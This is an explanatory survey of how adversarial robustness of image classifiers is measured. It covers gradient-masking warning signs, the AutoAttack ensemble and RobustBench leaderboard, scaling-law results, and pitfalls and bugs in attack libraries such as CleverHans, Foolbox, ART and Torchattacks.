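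The two defences whose claims held had good gradients, and their inventors had tested them well. The new attacks reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues to 47 percent, in line with the original claim. Cascade adversarial training, by Na and colleagues, uses an iterative attack to make adversarial examples on one network and adds them to the training data of another. This defence was weak, but its claim held because it was accurate. Its inventors had tested it with the Carlini–Wagner attack and reported only 16 percent accuracy at ε = 0.015, where the network of Mądry and colleagues kept more than 70 percent.

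### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a gradient attack is failing for the wrong reason.

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. An iterative attack can go wherever a single step goes and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck. In the strongest test by Xie and colleagues, FGSM left Inception-v3 with 32.8 percent accuracy and the Carlini–Wagner attack left 62.9 percent. The comparison is imperfect, because the Carlini–Wagner attack looked for the smallest change and a slight resizing can undo a change that barely crosses the boundary.
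- A black-box attack beats a white-box one. Someone with the weights can do everything that someone without them can. Images made on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced thermometer encoding to 67 percent accuracy, while the inventors' white-box attack had left about 80 percent.
- An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images. An unlimited budget is enough to break any image, so a failure is the attack's own. The unlimited white-box attack by Samangouei and colleagues fooled their strongest version of Defense-GAN less than 5 percent of the time.
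- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed. Blind search is so inefficient that even 100,000 random tries should not beat a working gradient.
- A larger budget doesn't produce more successes. It permits every change that a smaller one does, so the success rate should rise, and a much larger budget should raise it a lot.

These signs can appear on undefended networks too. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked networks trained on voting data. The gradients of two networks became zero, for much the same numerical reason as in defensive distillation, and a modified loss overcame this problem. On a third network, the success of a standard attack did not rise steadily as the budget grew.

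Any one of these signs is good evidence that an attack has failed, but finding none of them is much weaker evidence that it has worked. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that researchers had nonetheless begun to treat it as a sufficient test. They argue that it is not, particularly for defences that inject random noise into a network. Papers still use the signs as supporting evidence. *Fluently Lying* (2026), which attacks an object detector, argues against gradient masking on the grounds that white-box attacks worked while transferred images had almost no effect, but it leaves a full set of tailored attacks to future work.

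### What this means for an attack tool

An attack tool follows the gradient that the supplied classifier returns. If that gradient is zero, each PGD step multiplies the step size by zero, so the image stays at its starting point. The program finishes normally and counts the image as correctly classified. Goodfellow calls this kind of failure in CLEVER silent, because a good score doesn't show whether the network is robust or the method didn't apply.

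Xie and colleagues ran their attacks with CleverHans. On the version of Inception-v3 with 21 fixed patterns, the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced accuracy to 0.6 percent. On the version with random patterns, accuracy on the same images was 62.9 percent. The software had worked as intended, but the attack used gradients from the fixed-pattern version rather than from the randomized classifier being defended.

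Some tools include the remedies, but the user has to know when to apply them. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) provides EOT as a wrapper that averages a classifier's predictions and gradients over a chosen number of random transformations. Someone who tests a randomised defence without the wrapper may get a low attack success rate simply because the gradients are too noisy.

One direct check for gradient masking is to replace the defence's gradient with random noise and rerun the attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for a defence that compresses images before classification. The attack worked about as well with noise as with the gradient, which suggested that gradient masking accounted for the apparent robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that attack software has also computed incorrect gradients through newer defences that clean images with diffusion models, which remove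 noise in many small steps. According to the paper, correcting the differentiation required a purpose-built tool called DiffBreak.

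## AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

Anyone who runs PGD has to choose a step size, a number of steps, a loss and a number of restarts. Bad choices can make a network look more robust than it is, and the person choosing is usually the inventor of the defence. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein built AutoAttack so that nobody would have to adjust these settings for each new defence. In their 2020 paper, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, they observe that even inventors who tried to follow the testing guidelines of Carlini and colleagues could overestimate robustness.

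AutoAttack is the set of four attacks used in the re-tests in the previous sections. The user supplies a classifier, labelled images and a budget, and every other setting is the same for all networks.

### Auto-PGD

The first two parts of AutoAttack are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. Croce and Hein found that keeping one step size throughout weakens ordinary PGD. Its loss tends to level off after a few steps regardless of the step size, so a large number of steps is weak evidence that the attack is strong. PGD also doesn't adjust for how many steps remain or whether the loss is still rising.

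Auto-PGD begins with a step size of 2ε, enough to cross the whole allowed range at once, and reconsiders it at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75 percent of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the attack has found no higher loss since then.

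Each time the attack halves the step size, it continues from the image with the highest loss so far. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of eight colour steps, the first step size is 16. If 16 or fewer of the first 22 steps raised the loss, the step size drops to 8. If the attack halves it at each of the first five checkpoints, the step size is 0.5 after step 80. Starting with long steps lets the attack search the whole allowed range before shorter steps refine the best image found. Each move also combines three quarters of the ordinary PGD move with a quarter of the previous move, which keeps the early search from changing direction too abruptly.

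Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. Most of the networks where it did worse had masked gradients, and a fixed step size of 2ε worked best on those.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Auto-PGD runs once with cross-entropy and then with a new loss. Cross-entropy fails when the logits are very large, as defensive distillation showed, and the Carlini–Wagner loss also changes with their scale. Croce and Hein therefore divide one gap between logits by another. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

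$$\text{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{Z_y - \max_{i \ne y} Z_i}{Z_{\pi_1} - Z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $Z_{\pi_1}$ and $Z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the network is right and becomes positive when it is wrong.

Suppose the true class has a logit of 5, the next two have 3 and 1, and the other seven have 0. The DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by ten gives −(50 − 30)/(50 − 10), which is still −0.5. Adding a constant to every logit does not change the loss either. But multiplying the logits by ten lowers the probability of the second class from about 11 percent to about two in a billion, and the gradient of cross-entropy becomes almost zero.

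AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims at each of nine wrong classes in turn:

$$-\frac{Z_y - Z_t}{Z_{\pi_1} - (Z_{\pi_3} + Z_{\pi_4})/2}.$$

The denominator has to change because the target $t$ may be the third-ranked class. The original denominator would then equal the numerator, and the loss would stay at −1 whatever the attacker did.

The choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. Auto-PGD reduced average accuracy across the 43 networks to 54.00 percent with cross-entropy and 48.53 percent with the untargeted ratio loss. Replacing the best fixed-step PGD with Auto-PGD lowered average accuracy by only 0.84 points with cross-entropy and 1.94 points with the ratio loss. The Carlini–Wagner loss came within a point of the ratio loss on average, but it left accuracy up to 21 points higher on individual networks.

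### FAB and Square Attack

The third part, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), searches for the smallest change that produces a mistake. Like DeepFool, it treats the decision boundary as flat and repeats the calculation from each new position, but it also pulls the image back towards the original. The untargeted form needs a gradient for every class at every step, which takes too much computation for ImageNet's thousand classes. AutoAttack therefore uses the targeted form, which aims for one wrong class at a time, again for nine classes.

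The fourth part is Square Attack, the black-box attack from the MNIST challenge. It randomly alters the colour of square patches in the image, running the network up to 5,000 times per image. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot directly interfere with it, but it searches less efficiently than an attack with a good gradient.

The four attacks run in this order, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. An undefended network is quick to test because the first attack breaks nearly every image. An image that survives all four takes 1,900 gradient-based steps, plus 5,000 runs of the network for Square Attack.

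### What the re-tests found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. The table covers five CIFAR-10 networks, from Carmon and colleagues (2019), Qin and colleagues (2019), Zhang and Xu (2020), Wang and Zhang (2019), and Pang and colleagues (2020). For each network, it gives the accuracy, in percent, after each part of the attack at 8/255, and the accuracy the network's inventors had reported.

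| Network | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 62.5 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Qin | 52.81 | 55.70 | 52.85 | 53.28 | 60.01 | 52.84 |
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Pang | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |

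Zhang and Xu's network and Wang and Zhang's would still have looked robust if tested only with cross-entropy attacks. Changing the loss lowered each network's accuracy under attack by more than 30 percentage points. On Wang and Zhang's network, accuracy under the combined attacks was also more than two points lower than under the best single attack, because the attacks broke different images.

AutoAttack measured a lower accuracy than reported for 48 of the 49 networks without random parts. The exception was Qin and colleagues' network, for which AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points above the reported one. Qin and colleagues had already attacked the network with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

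Auto-PGD with the ratio loss was the most dependable of AutoAttack's four attacks. Alone, it brought robust accuracy below the reported figure on 45 of the 49 networks, and it was always less than 12 points behind the best attack. The largest gaps for the others were 89 points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB. Square Attack was still the strongest on most of the MNIST networks, and it brought robust accuracy below the reported figure on all nine.

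Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step when attacking defences that make random choices, as in expectation over transformation. They left out FAB because its images lie so close to the decision boundary that a slightly different random draw can make the classifier label them correctly again. Accuracy fell below the reported figure in all nine tests, in one case from 47.6 to 9.92 percent.

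These figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences rather than the ultimate attack. On the MNIST challenge network, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 88.50 percent, half a point above the lowest outside result. The bound can also be very tight. On an MNIST network that Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained for certified robustness, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 93.96 percent, while the certificates guarantee 93.32 percent.

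### How the leaderboard works

RobustBench tests every submitted network with the same attack, AutoAttack, which Croce and colleagues run themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures. It has four leaderboards for adversarial changes: CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) with an L∞ budget of 8/255, and ImageNet with an L∞ budget of 4/255. It has no leaderboard for MNIST.

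Three rules keep out defences that standard attacks are likely to misjudge:

- The network must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the image. This excludes thermometer encoding, for example.
- It must give the same output every time it sees the same image, which excludes random resizing and padding.
- It must not run an optimisation loop while classifying, as Defense-GAN does when it searches for a matching digit.

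The rules are based on experience with the nine defences of 2018. The excluded designs need attacks written specifically for them, and no standard attack works on them all. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may bias the ranking, and they intend to relax them if a reliable standard test appears. Until then, the leaderboard can't be used to compare the best admitted defence with those it excludes.

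The developer of a method must also publish a paper about it and give RobustBench the trained weights, but doesn't have to make the weights public. RobustBench may temporarily list a network without its weights and mark it as unverified.

AutoAttack warns the user when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks have finished. Such a drop is one of the warning signs from the previous section. Croce and colleagues added this warning because of the network by Xiao and colleagues described in the first section. With one start, Square Attack had fooled that network on far more images than the white-box attacks had, and FAB had found no adversarial examples. When Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack with 30 starts, the network's accuracy fell to 7.4 percent. Because the warning depends on Square Attack succeeding, AutoAttack gives no warning if a defence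 defeats all four of its attacks.

The board therefore accepts attacks from outsiders. Next to the AutoAttack figure, it lists the "best known" robust accuracy, the lowest that any accepted attack has produced. Most of the resulting corrections are tiny. On the CIFAR-100 board, an attack called MALT lowered the leading network's robust accuracy from 42.67 to 42.66 percent.

### The best figure on CIFAR-10

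The highest best-known accuracy on the CIFAR-10 board at 8/255 is 73.71 percent, from a network with a clean accuracy of 93.68 percent that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) presented in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Older copies of the board show 71.07 percent at the top, and *Auto-ART*, from April 2026, still describes 70.69 percent as the state of the art. But *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the network by Bartoldson and colleagues first in June 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 networks on this board in July, none newer than 2024.

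Bunzel names a different network as the most robust, with an AutoAttack score of 75.28 percent. Amini and colleagues made it by adding an operation called MeanSparse to the trained network by Bartoldson and colleagues. MeanSparse removes small variations in the network's internal values around their average. Where it replaces a value with the average, the gradient is zero. According to RobustBench, Auto-PGD combined with BPDA's smooth substitute lowers the accuracy to 73.10 percent, so the leaderboard ranks the network second.

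This is slightly less than the 73.71 percent of the network without MeanSparse. The pattern is the same on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard. The network had 42.66 percent robust accuracy before MeanSparse was added. With MeanSparse, it had 44.78 percent under AutoAttack and 42.25 percent under Auto-PGD with BPDA. All of these figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so they cannot prove that MeanSparse is useless, but no evidence of a gain remains on either leaderboard.

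### What raised the figure

The network from the CIFAR-10 challenge scored 44.04 percent under AutoAttack, so the best score has risen by almost 30 points since 2017. The method is still largely adversarial training. A comparison within one architecture, WideResNet-70-16, suggests that more training images account for much of the increase. This architecture has 70 layers and is 16 times as wide as the basic design. In 2020, one such network reached 57.14 percent using only the CIFAR-10 training photographs, and another reached 65.87 percent with extra real photographs, according to the list kept by Croce and colleagues. The next year, one trained with 100 million synthetic images from an image generator reached 66.10 percent. In 2023, Wang and colleagues reached 70.69 percent with better synthetic images. Training methods also improved, so the data account for only part of the 13.55-point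 increase.

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to work out how far this could go. They adversarially trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, using seven settings of the image generators that ranged from poor to very realistic. They then fitted formulas to the results, one of which is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

Here $L$ is the loss on test images, including attacked ones, $N$ is the number of weights, and $D$ is the number of training images. $A$, α and β are constants, while $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large they get.

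The fit implied that Wang and colleagues had used too large a network and too few images for the amount of computation they had. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network of 79 million weights, less than a third as many as Wang's, for longer with the same total computation. It reached 71.59 percent. To set the record, they used more computation, a network of 94 layers and 300 million different synthetic images.

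The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 percent, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. To see why, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test images that the record network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, tried to label the altered versions. In 727 cases, at most one of the four gave the right label, and no person gave it with high confidence. Some of these images no longer showed anything recognisable, and others clearly showed an object of the wrong class.

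Such an image is not strictly an adversarial example, because the attack has changed what it depicts. The usual budget is supposed to prevent this, and for ordinary networks it mostly seems to. An attack on a very robust network has to change the object itself to succeed. If the 727 judgments are right, nobody should expect a score of 100 percent on this leaderboard. Leaving those images out raises the record network's accuracy to 79.49 percent.

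The 90 percent ceiling is less certain. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that people would label 90.46 percent of the altered images correctly, which agrees well with the formula. But they assume that people would correctly label all 7,371 images the network got right, without having shown people those images. The formula also extrapolates a long way. They estimate that reaching human accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat more than $10^{21}$ for the record network.

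Highly robust networks are still less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary ones. Bunzel finds that the ten CIFAR-10 networks with the highest AutoAttack scores average 93.65 percent accuracy on unaltered photographs, while the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5 percent. Across the whole leaderboard, networks average 7.59 percentage points below an ordinary network of the same or similar design.

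### The price of the full test

Testing a robust network with AutoAttack takes a lot of computation because each image that withstands one attack must go through the next, and many researchers run only part of it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used Square Attack and Auto-PGD with both of its losses, but not FAB, on a fixed quarter of the test images. Its accuracies were about half a percentage point higher than those on RobustBench. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used all four attacks, but on only 1,024 images.

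Dropping an attack can only raise the measured accuracy, but using fewer images can raise or lower it. For a network with 70 percent robust accuracy, a random sample of 1,024 images gives a margin of error of almost 3 points in each direction, several times the gap between the first two places on the CIFAR-10 board. In a demonstration in RobustBench's instructions, Croce and colleagues run two of the four attacks on 50 images and get 52 percent for the network by Carmon and colleagues, which scores 59.53 percent in the full test. Running fewer attacks cannot lower the figure, so the difference must come from the choice of images.

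A shortened test is fine for comparing versions of a network during development, as long as every version is tested on the same images. Bartoldson and colleagues used 40 steps of PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss for their scaling study, knowing that this overestimates robust accuracy by about one point, and used AutoAttack for the final networks. A claim to beat the leaderboard by half a point needs the full test.

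### Fitting a defence to the test

AutoAttack's fixed settings make it convenient but also predictable. A researcher who runs it after every change to a defence and keeps whatever scores best will tend to keep, even unintentionally, some changes that make its four attacks fail without adding robustness, along with changes that do add it. Croce and colleagues foresaw this and gave it as a reason for inviting outside attacks. Some defences have scored well under AutoAttack and then failed against attacks tailored to them, as a later section describes.

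People who develop attacks face a similar problem, because for years they tested new ones mainly on two networks, one by Mądry and colleagues and one trained with TRADES. On the Mądry network, the top two attacks on the CIFAR-10 challenge board differed by only 0.03 points, too little to show which would do better on other networks. RobustBench offers dozens of trained networks for download, partly so that attack developers can test on more than two.

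### Proposed successors

Most recent proposals are meant to get the same result with less computation. For instance, Auto-PGD can start with cross-entropy and then switch to the ratio loss. This takes about as much computation as one untargeted run and succeeds about as often as the targeted version. Other testers combine several attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the classifier, which the next section covers.

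*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness of cross-entropy that is unrelated to the scale of the logits. Raising the cross-entropy loss lowers the probability of the true class but does not necessarily help any one wrong class overtake it. In the paper's example, one change to a photograph reduced the true class to 30.25 percent, but the network still classified it correctly because the strongest wrong class had only 20.24 percent. Another change fooled the network by raising a wrong class to 57.45 percent, although it left the true class at 34.74 percent and so produced a lower loss (1.06 against 1.20).

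The Sequential Difference Maximization attack works in stages. The first lowers the probability of the true class. Each later stage lowers the probability of another of the most probable classes, to raise that of the leading wrong class. The user sets the total number of steps, and a table shows how to divide them among the stages. With 100 steps, the attack runs five stages of ten steps each, then repeats them once.

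On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, SDM fooled the network on 58.79 percent of test images, compared with 57.28 percent for Auto-PGD and 56.55 percent for PGD, all with 500 steps. On a network trained with another method, MART, SDM reached 54.43 percent and Auto-PGD 49.37 percent. Auto-PGD's result there was close to PGD's 48.47 percent and well below the Carlini–Wagner attack's 53.70 percent. This suggests that Liu and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, although the ratio loss would have made it a stronger baseline.

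They also write that SDM was the strongest attack at every budget they tried, but their figures show Auto-PGD slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 16/255 and above (92.93 against 92.63 percent at 16/255). SDM's advantage is clearest when the attack can run for only a few steps, since Auto-PGD needed about 500 steps to reach full strength.

Liu and colleagues report that SDM alone does about as well as all of AutoAttack, and that the two together do better. This makes SDM a good candidate for adding to AutoAttack, but it has drawbacks as a replacement. Its settings were chosen from experience, and Liu and colleagues warn that a new architecture or dataset may require tuning by hand, which AutoAttack was meant to avoid. Its losses also use probabilities instead of logits, so very large logits should weaken its gradients as they do those of cross-entropy, and it has no black-box attack to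 use when its gradients fail.

*Auto-ART* keeps the standard attacks but first runs checks that need little compute, including a comparison of white-box and black-box results. It then repeats the attacks at several budgets under the L∞, L2 and L1 norms (L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes).

Croce and colleagues have said they would change the standard test if an attack that needs no tuning consistently beat AutoAttack on a wide range of networks with a similar amount of computation. The published comparisons of SDM cover mostly ordinary adversarially trained networks, where AutoAttack already does well. They don't show how SDM would perform on networks like the one by Xiao and colleagues, where the white-box attacks missed many of the adversarial examples that Square Attack found.

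## How far attack libraries can be trusted

AutoAttack comes with fixed settings, but most attack software lets the user choose the attack, the budget and the number of steps, and a bad choice can give a misleading result. The software can also cause a misleading result, because attacks with the same name may perform very differently in different libraries. In either case, the program often finishes without an error message, and the network looks more robust than it is.

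### The four main libraries

CleverHans, begun in 2016, is the oldest of the four. Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot used to maintain it, and the CleverHans Lab at the University of Toronto now does. It provides reference versions of standard attacks so that people don't overrate a defence after testing it with a weak attack they wrote themselves. The *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* says that high accuracy on a benchmark with these attacks "corresponds to a robust model", but no attack software can guarantee that. In April 2026, Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, listed 4.0.0 as the latest release and showed no new code for almost two years.

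Foolbox comes from Matthias Bethge's research group, which also produced the label-only attack that broke defensive distillation. Rauber and colleagues rebuilt it in *Foolbox Native* (2020) so that one version of each attack runs on PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, three systems for building neural networks. PyUp dates its latest release to March 2024, but it still had about 13,800 downloads in one month in mid-2026. Torchattacks, by Hoki Kim, is easy to use but works only with PyTorch. Version 3.5.1, out by February 2024, was still the newest on PyPI, the main index of Python software, in May 2026.

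The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is the broadest of the four and the most recently updated. IBM started the project and donated it to the Linux Foundation, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*. Besides adversarial examples, ART covers poisoned training data, stolen models and leaks of private training data. Cankurt's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)* counts more than 55 attacks and 30 defences, and dates the latest version, 1.20.1, to July 2025. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes a security hole in that version. One component loads model files unsafely, so a malicious file can run its own code on the tester's machine.

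An old release of an attack library can still contain a good attack, such as PGD, which has not changed since 2017, but the mistakes in that release also remain in use.

### What goes in and what comes out

With Torchattacks, a PGD attack takes two lines of code. The first specifies the network, ε, the step size and the number of steps. The second passes in a batch of images with their true labels and returns the altered images. The user selects the norm by choosing a version of the attack. Torchattacks works with pixel values between 0 and 1, while Foolbox and ART let the user set the valid range.

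After an attack library returns its images, the user has to run the network on them, then count and interpret the errors. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) complain in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* that such libraries mostly generate attacks and leave the comparison of results to the user.

The examples on the Torchattacks project page, PyPI's *Adversarial Attacks for PyTorch*, are fine for showing how to call the library, but anyone who copies their settings into a robustness test will run a weak attack. The current example uses four steps of 2/255 with ε set to 8/255, so a pixel can move only 8/255 in total, half the width of its allowed range. An early version of the page used steps of 8/255 with a budget of 4/255, so pixels could only jump between the edges of their range.

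### Correct software, wrong answer

Pixel scaling is easy to get wrong because many CIFAR-10 networks expect normalised images. Suppose a colour channel has a mean of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour value of 100 out of 255 is 0.392 on this scale, and normalisation turns it into (0.392 − 0.48)/0.25 = −0.35.

Suppose the user gives the library images that were normalised using a standard deviation of 0.25, and sets ε to 8/255, or 0.031. The attack can then change each normalised value by up to 0.031. On the original scale this is 0.031 × 0.25 = 0.0078, or two colour steps, so the user will report a budget of eight steps after testing with two.

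On MNIST, where the standard deviation is about 0.31, the same mistake shrinks a budget of 0.3 to about 0.09. According to Hummel and colleagues' figures, it could make an undefended network look more than 75 percent robust when its true robust accuracy is below 1 percent.

Clipping can cause the opposite error. If the library clips normalised values to between 0 and 1, it raises negative values such as −0.35 to 0, which corresponds to a colour value of 122, and lowers values above 1 to 1, which corresponds to 186. The photograph loses its dark and bright areas, and the network may misclassify it because of this change, which is far outside the budget. The usual remedy is to make normalisation the network's first layer, so that the library handles only raw pixels. Measuring the largest change in the returned images catches both errors.

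Another mistake is to supply probabilities where the attack needs logits. The program can't distinguish them, because both are lists of ten numbers. If a network's three highest logits are 50, 30 and 10, AutoAttack's ratio loss is −0.5. After a softmax, the highest probability is within about two billionths of 1 and the others are almost zero. The ratio loss then rounds to −1 and hardly changes when the image changes slightly.

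A PyTorch network can also be in the wrong mode during an attack. In training mode, dropout layers switch off random units, and batch normalisation rescales an image's internal values according to the other images in the batch. Adversarial images made in training mode may therefore not fool the same network in evaluation mode, which is the mode people use for predictions. If the clean accuracy measured just before the attack differs from the known figure, the mode or the pixel scaling is probably wrong.

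### One attack, several implementations

A careful user still depends on the library's code. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024; published at AAAI 2025) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks. The implementations came from the four libraries above, DeepRobust, the Adversarial Library, and the inventors' own code. The targets were four ImageNet networks and five CIFAR-10 networks. The CIFAR-10 networks were an undefended one, one trained for certified robustness, two with different kinds of adversarial training, and the network by Xiao and colleagues on which AutoAttack's white-box attacks had done badly.

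Nearly every attack ran with its default settings. Each could use the network at most 2,000 times per image. A prediction and a gradient computation counted separately, so this limit allowed 1,000 ordinary PGD steps. Attacks that need a fixed perturbation budget ε ran ten times per image. These runs doubled or halved ε at first, then narrowed it down to the smallest value that worked.

The benchmark scores an attack by its whole curve of accuracy against budget. For each image, Cinà and colleagues took the smallest successful change that any of the attacks had found, and drew a best-known curve from these. If $\rho$ is clean accuracy, $\varepsilon_0$ the budget at which the best-known curve reaches zero, and $A$ and $A^*$ the areas under the attack's curve and the best-known curve up to $\varepsilon_0$, then

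$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}.$$

Suppose two images are classified correctly and have best-known changes of 0.1 and 0.3. Then $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.3 and $A^*$ is the average, 0.2. An attack that needs changes of 0.2 and 0.3 has an area of 0.25 and scores (0.3 − 0.25)/(0.3 − 0.2), or 50 percent. An attack that finds nothing scores zero.

Averaged over the CIFAR-10 networks, targeted Auto-PGD came first under L∞ with 97.6 percent, and an attack called DDN came first under L2 with 92.9 percent. The table shows how much the library affects optimality, in percent, against a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

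| Source of the code | PGD, L∞ | PGD, L2 | Auto-PGD, L∞ | Auto-PGD, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventors | – | – | 98.4 | 96.0 |
| Adversarial Library | 95.9 | 29.4 | 98.7 | 95.7 |
| Foolbox | 94.6 | 86.4 | – | – |
| ART | 96.8 | 93.3 | 63.5 | 54.3 |
| Torchattacks | 97.8 | 94.9 | stopped at once | stopped at once |

The libraries nearly agree on PGD under L∞, the most common test, and disagree badly elsewhere. None is good at everything. The Adversarial Library supplied many of the top-ranked attacks, yet its L2 version of PGD did far worse than the others. (Jérôme Rony, who shares the lead authorship of *AttackBench*, also wrote that library and co-invented DDN.)

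Different default settings explain some of the gaps. Under the L1 norm on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9 percent and ART's version about 26. ART starts the attack from five random points instead of one, so it reached the benchmark's limit before it could try smaller values of ε. The gap is partly an effect of that limit, since extra starts should help someone testing at a single ε with time to spare. On ImageNet under L∞, the original scored 39.1 percent and the Adversarial Library's version 97, because the original used cross-entropy loss by default and the Adversarial Library used the ratio loss.

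The result for Torchattacks is more worrying. When it received images in batches, its Auto-PGD ran the network once and stopped without computing a gradient. It was recorded as succeeding on 7.6 percent of images, almost certainly the ones the network already got wrong. Given one image at a time, the same code worked about as well as the original implementation. The detailed results of Cinà and colleagues list an optimality of 63.2 percent for the batch run under L∞, although their definition should give zero. Their scores for attacks that rarely succeed are therefore doubtful, but this doesn't affect the comparison between attacks that succeeded on nearly every image.

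A high score on one network is also weak evidence that an attack will work on another. The inventors' version of FAB, one of AutoAttack's four parts, scored 96.6 percent under L∞ on the network in the table and 0.8 percent on the one by Xiao and colleagues.

### Finding out why an attack failed

AttackBench keeps the best image an attack comes across, even if the attack returns a different one. It therefore can't reveal an error in the PGD code of all four main libraries. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) found that the code returned the last image of the search, even when that image did not fool the network and an earlier one had. The error was in CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. Version 4.0.0 is still the latest release of CleverHans, but the other three libraries have published newer versions since.

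This is one of six ways a gradient attack can fail, according to Pintor and colleagues, who devised an automatic test for each.

| Failure | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | A smooth substitute (BPDA) |
| Noisy gradient | The loss differs by 10 percent or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Averaging over random draws |
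| Wrong image returned | An earlier image fooled the network but the last one does not | Keep the best image |
| Search stopped too soon | The last ten steps brought at least 1 percent of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or longer ones |
| Attack aimed at a stand-in | The image fools the stand-in but not the defended network | Attack the whole defence |
| Search stuck | An attack with no limit on the change fails | A different loss |

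The tester checks the first two on a few images before running the attack, the next three afterwards, and the last only if the attack is still failing for no visible reason. Software can handle the first four remedies fairly easily, but the last two need someone who understands the defence.

Pintor and colleagues tried the tests on seven defences, using 100 images for each. The table gives each defence's accuracy, in percent, under a repeat of the original test, under Auto-PGD with each of its two losses, and under their corrected attack.

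| Defence | Original test | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, ratio loss | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-Winners-Take-All (Xiao and colleagues) | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble diversity | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
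| Deep neural rejection | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

The ensemble defence, which combines several deliberately different networks, kept 48 percent accuracy because the attack was too short. Ten steps of 0.003 can move a pixel by at most 0.030, slightly less than the budget of 0.031. With 100 steps, accuracy fell to zero. The returned-image error mattered most where the gradients were noisy, affecting 23 percent of the images for k-Winners-Take-All and 33 percent for the random transformations.

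Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, did not solve the problem either, because each of its losses failed badly in at least one case. For example, deep neural rejection gives nearly equal scores to all classes for unfamiliar images, so the denominator of the ratio loss is close to zero and the loss stops being useful.

The tests detected no failures on two networks that earlier researchers had evaluated properly, one undefended and one adversarially trained. But Pintor and colleagues chose most of the defences because others had already shown that the original evaluations were wrong, and they set the thresholds using the same networks. The experiment therefore shows that the tests catch known mistakes. The best evidence that they can catch new ones is the result on deep neural rejection, which nobody had broken before.

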